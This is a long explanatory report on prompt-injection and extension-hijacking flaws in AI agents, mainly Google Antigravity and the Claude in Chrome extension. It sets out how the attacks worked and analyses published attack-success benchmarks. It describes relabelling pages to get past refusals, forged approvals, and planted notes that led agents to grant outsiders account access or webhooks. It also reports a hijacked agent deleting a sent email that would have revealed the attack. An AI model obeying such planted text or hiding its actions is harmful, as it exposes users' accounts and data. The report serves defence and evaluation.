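The agent leaked the key through an image in its chat. To display an image from the internet, a program must request it from a server, and that request can carry data. Google had listed this route among its known issues the previous November, so it had been open for about seven months.

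This time Antigravity first asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token", but the prompt showed neither the command nor the destination. The user approved. Odson and Morris argue that a prompt protects the user only if it shows the actual command and where the data will go. Irshad and colleagues make much the same complaint about approval prompts in general.

The test favored the attacker in one respect, because the user had told the agent to do what the page said, which is more reckless than asking for help with a technical guide. But in saying so, the user did not agree to send the page their keys, and nothing in the prompt suggested that this would happen.

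### Antigravity now

Google released version 2.1.1 five days after 0DIN published. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, the release included "specific agent security fixes". In strict mode, the agent now has to ask before it accesses certain sensitive folders. It is unclear whether the fixes also stop leaks through images.

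The defaults have improved, at least in the command-line version. According to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the agent now asks before it runs a command, changes a file or calls an outside service, unless the user has approved the action in advance. In the main application, users can allow or block addresses for each project, and the browser subagent asks before it connects to Chrome. Antigravity now comes with Chrome DevTools for agents, the browser bridge described earlier, according to Google's product page for the bridge.

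The command-line version also lists `.env` among the files the agent always needs permission to access. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, xfox reports that the agent read the file without asking, though Google's forum staff couldn't reproduce this. xfox's small test project shows why the rule is hard to enforce. It contains a program that loads a value from `.env` and prints it, so an agent that runs the program can see the value without opening the file.

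A sandbox could close this gap if it kept the real keys out, but it is off by default in the command-line version. It was also off in the editor when DeepakNess, a developer who blogs about such tools, tried it. DeepakNess turned the sandbox on, was repeatedly asked to run the same command, and turned it off again. *Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI и Antigravity* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that the sandboxes of all four tools could be bypassed through ordinary configuration files.

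### Whether a warning is enough

In Google's defense, Antigravity displays a notice about data leaks when it first opens, and users could choose to approve every terminal command. That setting would probably have made the agent in PromptArmor's demonstration ask before it printed the keys. But asking about everything has a real drawback. One Hacker News commenter found agents "basically useless" if they have to do so, and preferred to sandbox them completely.

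But Google recommended the settings that made the attack possible, and had called them "a good balance" in a developer article. Users also could not easily act on the warning about untrusted projects. Mindgard found that the agent never finished loading if a user declined to trust a project's folder.

PromptArmor thinks it "extremely implausible" that users will check every action and keep sensitive data away from the agent, and the product's design supports that view. Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally. It can also start tasks on a schedule, when the user may not be at the computer. Google's *Browser Subagent View* explains that the main conversation hides the subagent's clicks and page visits until the user expands them. In the bug report *Google Antigravity Subagent Browser*, a business user complains that the browser has run without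 a visible window since version 2.0.

The critics have the stronger argument about the original defaults. They usually recommend more human approval, which Embrace The Red wanted for MCP tools in particular because Antigravity then ran them without asking. But an approval prompt did not prevent the leak in the 0DIN case, because the user was present and approved it.

Willison suggests giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little from a stolen key even if the user doesn't notice the attack. This would have made the Amazon credentials in PromptArmor's demonstration much less valuable, but the attacker would still have got the code.

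## Flaws in the Claude in Chrome extension, 2025 to 2026

PromptArmor and 0DIN attacked Antigravity by misleading its model. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that connects a model to the browser may not need to mislead the model. The attacker's instruction arrives by the same route as the user's, so the model has little basis for rejecting it.

Claude in Chrome takes instructions from the user through its side panel, from Claude Code, and from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, which can start example tasks for new users. The extension therefore has to check that an instruction really comes from its user. Between December 2025 and July 2026, three security companies got past its checks, each time through the example tasks.

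### ShadowPrompt: any address under claude.ai

Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, reported the first flaw on 26 December 2025, eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans. When Koi published its findings in March 2026, the extension had more than 3 million users.

The extension accepted instructions from any address ending in claude.ai, not just the main site. Browsers treat these addresses as separate origins, so the extension's rule was looser than the browser's. One of the addresses hosted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Arkose Labs, an outside company, supplied the puzzles, and an old version that was still online had a cross-site scripting flaw. An attacker could use the flaw to run a script at that address, and the extension passed the script's instructions to Claude as if the user had typed them.

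Koi says that once a user visited a malicious website, an attacker could read the user's Google Drive, export past conversations with Claude or send emails in the user's name, without a click or an approval prompt. In its demonstration, Koi stole a token that gave lasting access to the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On 15 January it released a version that accepted instructions only from the exact address of the main site. The Hacker News, a security news site, identified this as version 1.0.41. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the faulty puzzle was still online, leaving people with older versions of the extension exposed. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle on 19 February. Koi retested five days later, found both problems fixed and praised Anthropic's security team for its speed.

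### ClaudeBleed: any script on the right page

The January fix limited the source of the instructions to one website, claude.ai, but other browser extensions can also run scripts there. Ad blockers and grammar checkers work this way, by adding scripts to the pages a user visits. On 27 April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that another extension could use such a script on claude.ai to give Claude any instruction. Claude in Chrome checked which site a message came from, but not which script had sent it.

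LayerX calls this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Claude in Chrome had access to the user's accounts and relied on whether a request came from claude.ai to decide who had sent it. An attacker who could send requests from claude.ai could therefore use those accounts without having the credentials for them.

LayerX used a test extension to make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

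The test extension asked for no special permissions, which LayerX thinks would help a malicious one pass review. But it did have to run a script on claude.ai. Chrome normally tells users at installation if an extension can read and change their data on a site, though few people would see a reason to worry about that message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the rogue script could answer as the user, and Claude eventually accepted repeated general agreement as approval for the action it had asked about. Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX bypassed these refusals by changing the labels on the page so that sharing looked like a harmless action. This demonstration is less impressive if the test extension changed the labels itself, because an extension with that much control over Drive's pages could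 probably have shared the file without Claude.

### The dispute over the May fix

Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem from an earlier report and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. When version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, LayerX found that part still there. Anthropic had instead added approval prompts in the side panel, where another extension can't press the buttons.

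LayerX called the fix partial, for two reasons. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" never saw the new prompts, so the original attack still worked on them. For everyone else, a rogue extension could open a second side panel that behaved as if the user had made that choice. LayerX wanted Anthropic to make the extension verify the sender of each message and tie every approval to one action. Anthropic did not respond when a reporter asked about the research, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*.

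Anthropic restricted the extension further that month. By version 1.0.72, a script on claude.ai could no longer send Claude its own text and could only choose from nine tasks that Anthropic had written into the extension.

### The simulated click

On 21 May, Manifold Security, which monitors AI agents, reported that another browser extension could start those nine tasks. Claude in Chrome began a task when it registered a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude in Chrome didn't check that record, so another extension could fake the click.

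Three of the tasks are practice prompts, and three operate the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar, according to The Hacker News (2026). In the default mode at the time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. With "Act without asking" on, the task ran immediately, and Manifold scored the flaw at 9.6, or critical.

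The higher score seems high for what the flaw can do alone. In one of the Gmail examples, Claude finds promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. That would be annoying, but it wouldn't send the user's mail to the attacker. The Salesforce task could do more damage because it changes sales records. The flaw would also be more serious combined with prompt injection, since the attacker could choose when Claude read an inbox containing a malicious email.

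Manifold reported a second weakness in the side panel, which skips all permission checks if its address contains a certain setting. Only the extension can create such an address, so an attacker would first need another flaw. Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is the intended use, but LayerX had opened a panel without approvals only weeks earlier, so another flaw of that kind is plausible.

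Anthropic acknowledged both reports within a day. It then closed the report about clicks too, because it was already tracking the underlying problem in the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News, however, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold checked version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had first tested, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked the extension and confirmed this. Outsiders can't see the internal report, so they can't tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

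Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the list of nine tasks changed what other extensions could ask for without restricting which extensions could ask. Manifold says one more line of code would make the extension reject simulated clicks. That would be worth adding, but it wouldn't fully confirm that a request came from the user, because a script that can alter a page can also influence what a real click lands on.

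### Reports that Anthropic closed without a fix

Zenity Labs found that a malicious email could lead Claude to run harmful scripts in the user's signed-in accounts, letting an attacker take over accounts on other services. Zenity reported the problem on 27 December 2025, a day after Koi's report, and sent a second report describing the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second report the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. Anthropic closed the first report on 27 January as "informative", which usually means a report is useful but doesn't call for a fix.

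Anthropic's classification makes some sense, because the user did ask Claude to summarise the latest emails, and Claude then obeyed text in one of them. Checking who sent the command would not have stopped the attack. But "informative" is an odd label for a demonstrated account theft. Zenity says the risks persist, and it showed its attacks on Claude in Chrome and four other AI browsers at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

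The channel between Claude Code and the extension has a similar problem identifying the sender. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, found that the channel accepted commands from any program running under the user's account. Such a program could also edit the extension's stored list of approved sites, because nothing in the list proved that the user had made the entries. Using both weaknesses, Hand's test program could run scripts on a site the user had never approved, without prompting the user.

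Anthropic closed this report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Many software companies exclude such attacks for the same reason, and malware with that access can do plenty of harm without Claude. The argument is weaker when the program running on the computer is a coding agent. Claude Fable 5 built its own browser controls on Willison's machine. On a computer with the extension installed, an agent with an unrestricted command line might be able to use this channel even if its user had left the browser tools off.

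### The same mistake in other products

Later research suggests that other companies' AI assistants have similar flaws. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that Forever Security, another security company, had used one method to hijack AI assistants in five products, including Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and a rogue extension could insert code into that page. Google fixed the problem in Chrome in January, and Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July. The Claude finding rests on Forever Security's own account. Anthropic paid $600 for it, the smallest of the five rewards, while Google and Perplexity paid $7,000 each. The Claude attack could control the agent but, unlike the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, couldn't read files on the computer.

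A flaw in another Claude product, Dispatch, did let a rogue browser extension reach the user's computer. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, the report on Forever Security's test, showed that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. A rogue extension there could send tasks as the user and press the approval buttons, which appeared on the same page. In the test, Claude Desktop installed a software package that opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for malicious software. Weizman warns that an extension on an employee's home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but Forever Security did not demonstrate this.

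Weizman objects that a signed-in session doesn't prove the user gave the command. The same is true of webmail, but a mistake there exposes only a mailbox.

Anthropic accepted the Dispatch report as valid in May, then closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. In October it told the researchers that it would retire the feature, ideally by the end of the month. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the flaw was still exploitable in early November. Anthropic's help page said existing users could keep Dispatch "for now". Weizman says two other Claude features allow the same attack, but he hasn't yet published a test of them.

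### What is closed in the current version

The extension had reached version 1.0.105 by 4 November 2026, with 21 million users, according to Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*. ShadowPrompt has been fixed. ClaudeBleed has been fixed in its original form, since other extensions can no longer write Claude's instructions through the example tasks, but in July the extension still could not reliably tell who was making a request. The simulated click worked in version 1.0.80, and there seems to be no public confirmation that a later release fixed it, though Anthropic may have done so without announcing it.

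When Anthropic took the extension out of beta on 26 August, it described its defences against prompt injection in detail but didn't mention rogue extensions. The action classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. This is much less useful if the request is forged, because the actions will match it. It also looks for risky actions, so it might still stop Claude from sharing a private file with a stranger, but it seems less likely to stop one of the nine tasks that Anthropic wrote.

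There are no public reports of anyone using these flaws outside research. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack would look much like Claude's ordinary work in the browser. In LayerX's email test, Claude also deleted the message that would have revealed the attack.

Users can reduce the risk by removing extensions they don't fully trust that have access to claude.ai. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile to keep Claude away from sensitive accounts, and this can also reduce the risk from other extensions. Chrome installs extensions separately for each profile, so a user can set up a profile where Claude in Chrome is the only extension.

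## Tests of whether web pages can hijack browser agents

Most of the flaws in Claude in Chrome let an attacker send instructions as if they came from the user. Prompt injection only requires the agent to read a page that contains the attacker's instructions. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity showed that this can work, but not how often. Developers and researchers estimate the success rate by staging attacks and counting how many succeed. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from no successes in hundreds of attempts to success in every attempt, and much of the difference comes from how they built the tests.

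### How a test works

A test starts with a task, the pages the agent will use and the attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask an agent to compare reviews of kettles, and the tester might plant a review with instructions to send the user's address to another website. The agent does the task on a copy of the shop's website, and a program checks whether the address reached the other site. The agent's account would be less reliable, since a hijacked agent may report only that it has compared the kettles.

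The agent also has to see the planted text. If it never opens the page with the bad review, the attack fails, but the agent hasn't resisted anything. Anthropic therefore selects browser test scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, in a screenshot or in the page's text.

Models can respond differently to the same page, so testers usually run each scenario several times. Each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%.

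Some tests replay a fixed collection of known attacks. These are easy to repeat, but a model that does well on them may still fall for a new attack. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which improves its attacks based on how the agent responds. For coding and on-screen tasks, Anthropic uses Shade, an adaptive attack program from the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks on the same scenarios used for scoring, and gets 200 attempts at each. Most real attackers face a harder task, because they can't rehearse on the victim's exact set-up and repeated failures may get them noticed.

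The tester also decides which safeguards to leave on. A test without safeguards measures the model alone, while leaving them on gives a result closer to what users experience. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards is auto mode, which combines the action classifier with probes that scan incoming content for planted instructions.

### Attempts and scenarios

Testers count successes in two ways. If a test has S scenarios and k attempts at each, the rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by S × k. The rate per scenario is the number of scenarios with at least one success divided by S.

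The share of hijacking attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In July 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 11 scenarios, or 8.5%. For the older Opus 4.8, the rates were 31.5% of attempts and 63% of scenarios.

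The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken can't be worked out from each other, because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 3.70% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰, or about 31%, and about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have been broken instead of 11. Opus 5 resisted every attempt in the other 118 scenarios, but in those 11 the attacks succeeded more than four times out of ten on average.

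The choice of rate can change which set-up looks safer. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in a slightly smaller share of attempts with thinking on (0.93%) than off (1.01%), but they succeeded in nine scenarios with it on and seven with it off. These differences are too small to mean much, but a company could report only the more flattering rate.

### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published browser figures since it first previewed the Chrome extension:

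| Date | Model | Test | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Extension's first preview | 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same as above | 3.70% | 0% |
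| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | Same as above | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Same as above | 2.64% | 0% |

The 2026 figures are for runs with thinking on, and "safeguards" in those rows means auto mode.

The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Between August and November, Anthropic changed the attacker as well as the model and the safeguards, so the fall in the attack success rate from 11.2% to 1.4% reflects all three changes. The November results separate their effects better, because Anthropic ran the new attacker, which tried and combined techniques already known to work, against several models with both the old and new safeguards. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards reduced the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 10.8% with the old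 safeguards and 1.9% with the new ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new safeguards. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

Anthropic was using different attacks by the time it tested Opus 4.8, so the model's 31.5% attack success rate doesn't show that the company's models had become easier to hijack since 2025. Without auto mode, about 400 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, and with it only one did. With thinking off, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode.

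No attack on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off. The absence of successful attacks therefore depended on auto mode as well as the model, though a headline in The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to hijack. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers at least as capable overall as Opus 5, compared with under 1% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

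### Fable 5.1 and the model that answers in its place

The September test had 110 scenarios. Anthropic says its attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. In July, it had described its browser test as adaptive. Attacks adapted to an older model may be much less dangerous to a newer one.

The new test also included fallbacks, the switches to an older model that Willison saw in his session with Fable 5. Of the 29 successful attacks in Fable 5.1's test, 21 came after a switch, and 20 of those were against Opus 4.8, although that model took over in only 11% of attempts. The published percentages imply that roughly one in six attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, and under 1% when Fable 5.1 did.

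A filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable's hacking skills therefore made some sessions easier for web pages to hijack, because it handed them to a more vulnerable model. Auto mode stopped all these attacks on Fable 5.1. The one attack that got past auto mode in September was against Fable 5, after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

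Changes to the test also make figures from different system cards hard to compare. Opus 5's rate with thinking fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in September, although the model was the same. Anthropic has also corrected results from some earlier tests of Claude 5 models on coding and on-screen tasks, because Gray Swan had left thinking on in runs labelled "without thinking". Anthropic first reported a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 on the on-screen tasks without thinking. The corrected figure, which now includes fallbacks, is 3.57%.

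Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. But it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in that comparison, so resisting hijacking by a web page is a separate ability from refusing a malicious user.

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new model's system card, shows that the card again has a section on prompt injection. The September figures for Fable 5.1 describe the previous version, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 is a good reason not to assume that a newer model is as resistant as the older one.

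### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to evaluate how Claude Code compares with Codex, which Anthropic's own tests don't show. The company reported the evaluation in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each, a planted instruction tried to make the agent do something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking private data, committing financial fraud or helping to steal a password. The firm ran every scenario ten times, making 720 attempts for each set-up:

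| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with Auto-review, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| Codex with Full Access, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

Auto-review is Codex's counterpart to auto mode, and Codex's Full Access setting removes the checks. Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09% for Claude Code with permissions bypassed. If that average covers the same three models, about two of the 2,160 attempts succeeded.

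These attacks hardly ever worked on the Claude models even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The comparison is good evidence that the models resisted this set of attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode helps. The July browser test of Opus 4.8 is much better evidence that it does, because hundreds of attacks worked without auto mode and only one worked with it. For Codex, Auto-review reduced the number of successful attacks by about 70%.

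Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, a set of MCP tools that do little more than pass commands to Chrome. This made the comparison fairer but left out the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic itself says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. Codex users with OpenAI's extension might face less risk than the measured 5.83%, while Claude users might face more than the measured zero because the test also left out the flaws in Anthropic's extension.

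The firm tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models it reported on, so every reported model faced attacks designed for a different one. It isn't clear which models this favoured. Attacks that worked on one Claude model might carry over more easily to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Claude's zeros more impressive. But Anthropic may also have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses when it trained the later models. Tuning attacks separately on each model would make the test more conclusive.

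Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The company did not see the scenarios in advance and so could not prepare for them, which strengthens the test. But the test covers the Claude Code and Codex versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so the 5.83% figure shouldn't be applied to Codex today.

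### What zero successes can show

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

All 720 attempts failed, which would be quite surprising if the true success rate were higher than about 0.42%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same figure.

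But the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent. The clustering in the Opus 5 results shows that an agent tends either to resist a scenario every time or to fall for it often. In the extreme case, where the first attempt's result determines the other nine, the test would have only 72 independent observations and the bound would rise to about 4.1%.

| Test with no successes | Upper bound if all attempts are independent | Upper bound if only scenarios are |
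|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, each Claude model in auto mode | 0.42% | 4.1% |
| Opus 5 in auto mode, July | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Fable 5.1 in auto mode, September | 0.27% | 2.7% |

The second bound is safer for judging how many scenarios of this kind could break the agent. Based on the Trajectory Labs results, up to about one in 25 similar scenarios might do so within ten tries. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be far lower. Even a low rate matters because attackers can repeat an attack with little effort. If 10,000 agents read the same planted email and 0.4% obeyed it, the attacker would hijack 40 of them.

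Clustering affects the Codex figure too. Each scenario could contribute at most ten successes, so the 42 successes could have come from anywhere between 5 and 42 of the 72 scenarios.

These calculations all assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, so they don't account for a better attacker. In September Anthropic published results showing how badly that assumption can fail. Gray Swan had trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the old one. Against the same model, Opus 5 with thinking on and no probes, the success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

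The probes lowered the new attacker's success rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Fable 5.1 was lower, at 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them. Without probes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one.

Anthropic calls this a stress test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used to score it. The test covered coding rather than browsing, and used the probes but not auto mode's action classifier, which might have stopped many of the attacks. Still, Anthropic's zero success rates for browser attacks come from attacks developed against an older model, and an attacker trained as thoroughly as this one against the current model could do better.

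### The software around the model

A browser agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model the user's request and a description of the page, then carries out the model's actions. In *Harness Matters* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested how much the harness affects security by combining several open-source harnesses with different models. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time overall. Commercial agents did better but were still vulnerable.

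The 32.55% figure covers malicious requests from the user and deceptive page designs, such as misleading buttons, as well as hijacking by web pages. The test used attack methods that at least two earlier studies had confirmed, so it measures how agents handle known tricks rather than an attacker who adapts.

An agent can avoid an attack because it is bad at using websites. To control for this, Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task that needed the same steps. They counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could do the harmless version. Many tests lack this control, and it is the most useful feature of theirs. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, so the agent seems to resist 80% of them. If it can complete only 40 of the harmless tasks, including the 20 that match the successful attacks, it has resisted 20 of the 40 attacks it was able to carry out, or half.

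With this correction, the harness and the model both had statistically significant effects, and so did their combination. A model that looked safe in one harness could look worse in another. Wu and colleagues then changed individual parts of the harnesses. Filtering the page content shown to the model helped against malicious pages, as did making the model plan around the user's original goal.

Anthropic's browser results may not fully apply to Claude Code, because the company ran the 2026 tests in Claude Cowork, another of its products that can control a browser. Auto mode works in both, but Claude Code also has access to a terminal and the project's files. An attacker who fails to make an agent misuse a web page might still get it to run a command. The Trajectory Labs evaluation did use Claude Code, but not Anthropic's extension, so neither evaluation covers the full setup a developer uses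 when connecting Claude Code to Chrome.

### Approving access for a stranger

Planted instructions can be much less conspicuous than an order to send out the user's address. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) gave agents a page with a short note that presented an approval as a routine step in the work, without telling them to ignore the user.

In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. The note led the agent to a consent screen where an outside application was requesting access to the user's account, and the agent approved it. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending set-up tasks. The agent arranged for the account's billing events to go to an outsider by registering a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends information. Both kinds of access continue after the agent has finished and the browser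 is closed.

The attack worked in all 73 runs against agents built on the open-source framework browser-use and running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. When a harmless note replaced the attack, no agent in 92 runs tried to approve or register anything.

The 73 runs come from only two scenarios, so they show that the attack can work very reliably, but not that it works on every website. Hossen also used a simulated service that required no login or second confirmation, and agents without the safeguards of a commercial product. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and both models are now a generation or more old. The webhook case is also debatable, because the user had asked for whatever set-up the page listed, though not for the outsider's address.

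Hossen next told Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrustworthy and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The attack on the consent screen still worked in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, with clearer labels and wording, it worked in only 1 of 10. Testing only that version would have made the instruction look like a fairly good defence.

The remedy that worked was outside the model. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the user's task authorises. Each entry for a consent screen specifies the application, the account and the type of access, and each entry for a webhook specifies the address. The service accepts a consent or webhook request only if it matches an entry on the list. For a task that asks for a summary, the list is empty, so the service rejects every such request.

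With this check in place, the agents were deceived by the note in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected the request every time. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. In another test, the user authorised access to one account but the page asked for access to a different one. Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the check blocked each attempt.

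Hossen's check would work only if websites supported it and somebody turned the user's request into a list. If the agent writes the list after reading the page, the attacker can influence it, and if users have to write it, many won't bother. An action classifier needs no support from the website and might flag approving access as unrelated to writing a summary. It is less clear that it would flag the webhook, since registering one looks like part of the set-up the user asked for.

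### Pages that change before the agent acts

A page can also mislead an agent without any planted instructions, by changing between when the agent looks and when it acts. DynWeb, a set of tests by Jiang and colleagues, measures this on artificial pages and real websites. In the tests, the attacker controls one site that the agent visits but can't tamper with the agent, its model or its instructions, and the site has to keep working normally for people.

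DynWeb covers two other kinds of change besides elements that move under the agent's click, like the Forbes advertisement. A one-time code or session can expire while the model is thinking, which may leave the agent retrying until the site locks it out. A value can also change while the page looks the same. For example, a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs less than £50. The agent sees £45 and decides to buy, but the price rises to £60 before it presses the button.

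An ordinary prompt injection test would miss the change in ticket price because its probes would have no planted instruction to find. An action classifier given only the old price would also accept the click, since the user asked the agent to buy the ticket. An agent could therefore resist the planted text in every test and still overspend.

Jiang and colleagues' last-moment check should detect the new ticket price, cancel the purchase and tell the user, unless the price changes in the last fraction of a second. A check at the service, like Hossen's, could work even then. If the ticket seller knew the user's limit was £50, it could refuse the sale at £60 whatever the agent had seen.

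## Human approval against automated review: Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Few websites offer a check like Hossen's, so the user or an action classifier usually decides whether to allow an agent's next action. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment comparing the two. People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. A week later Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans.

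### One dangerous prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

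The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
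| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

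Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, which fatigue doesn't explain. They may not have read or understood the prompt, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are for harmless commands, so a perfect reviewer might also approve 97% of them. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

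Users' settings give a better idea of how they feel about the prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

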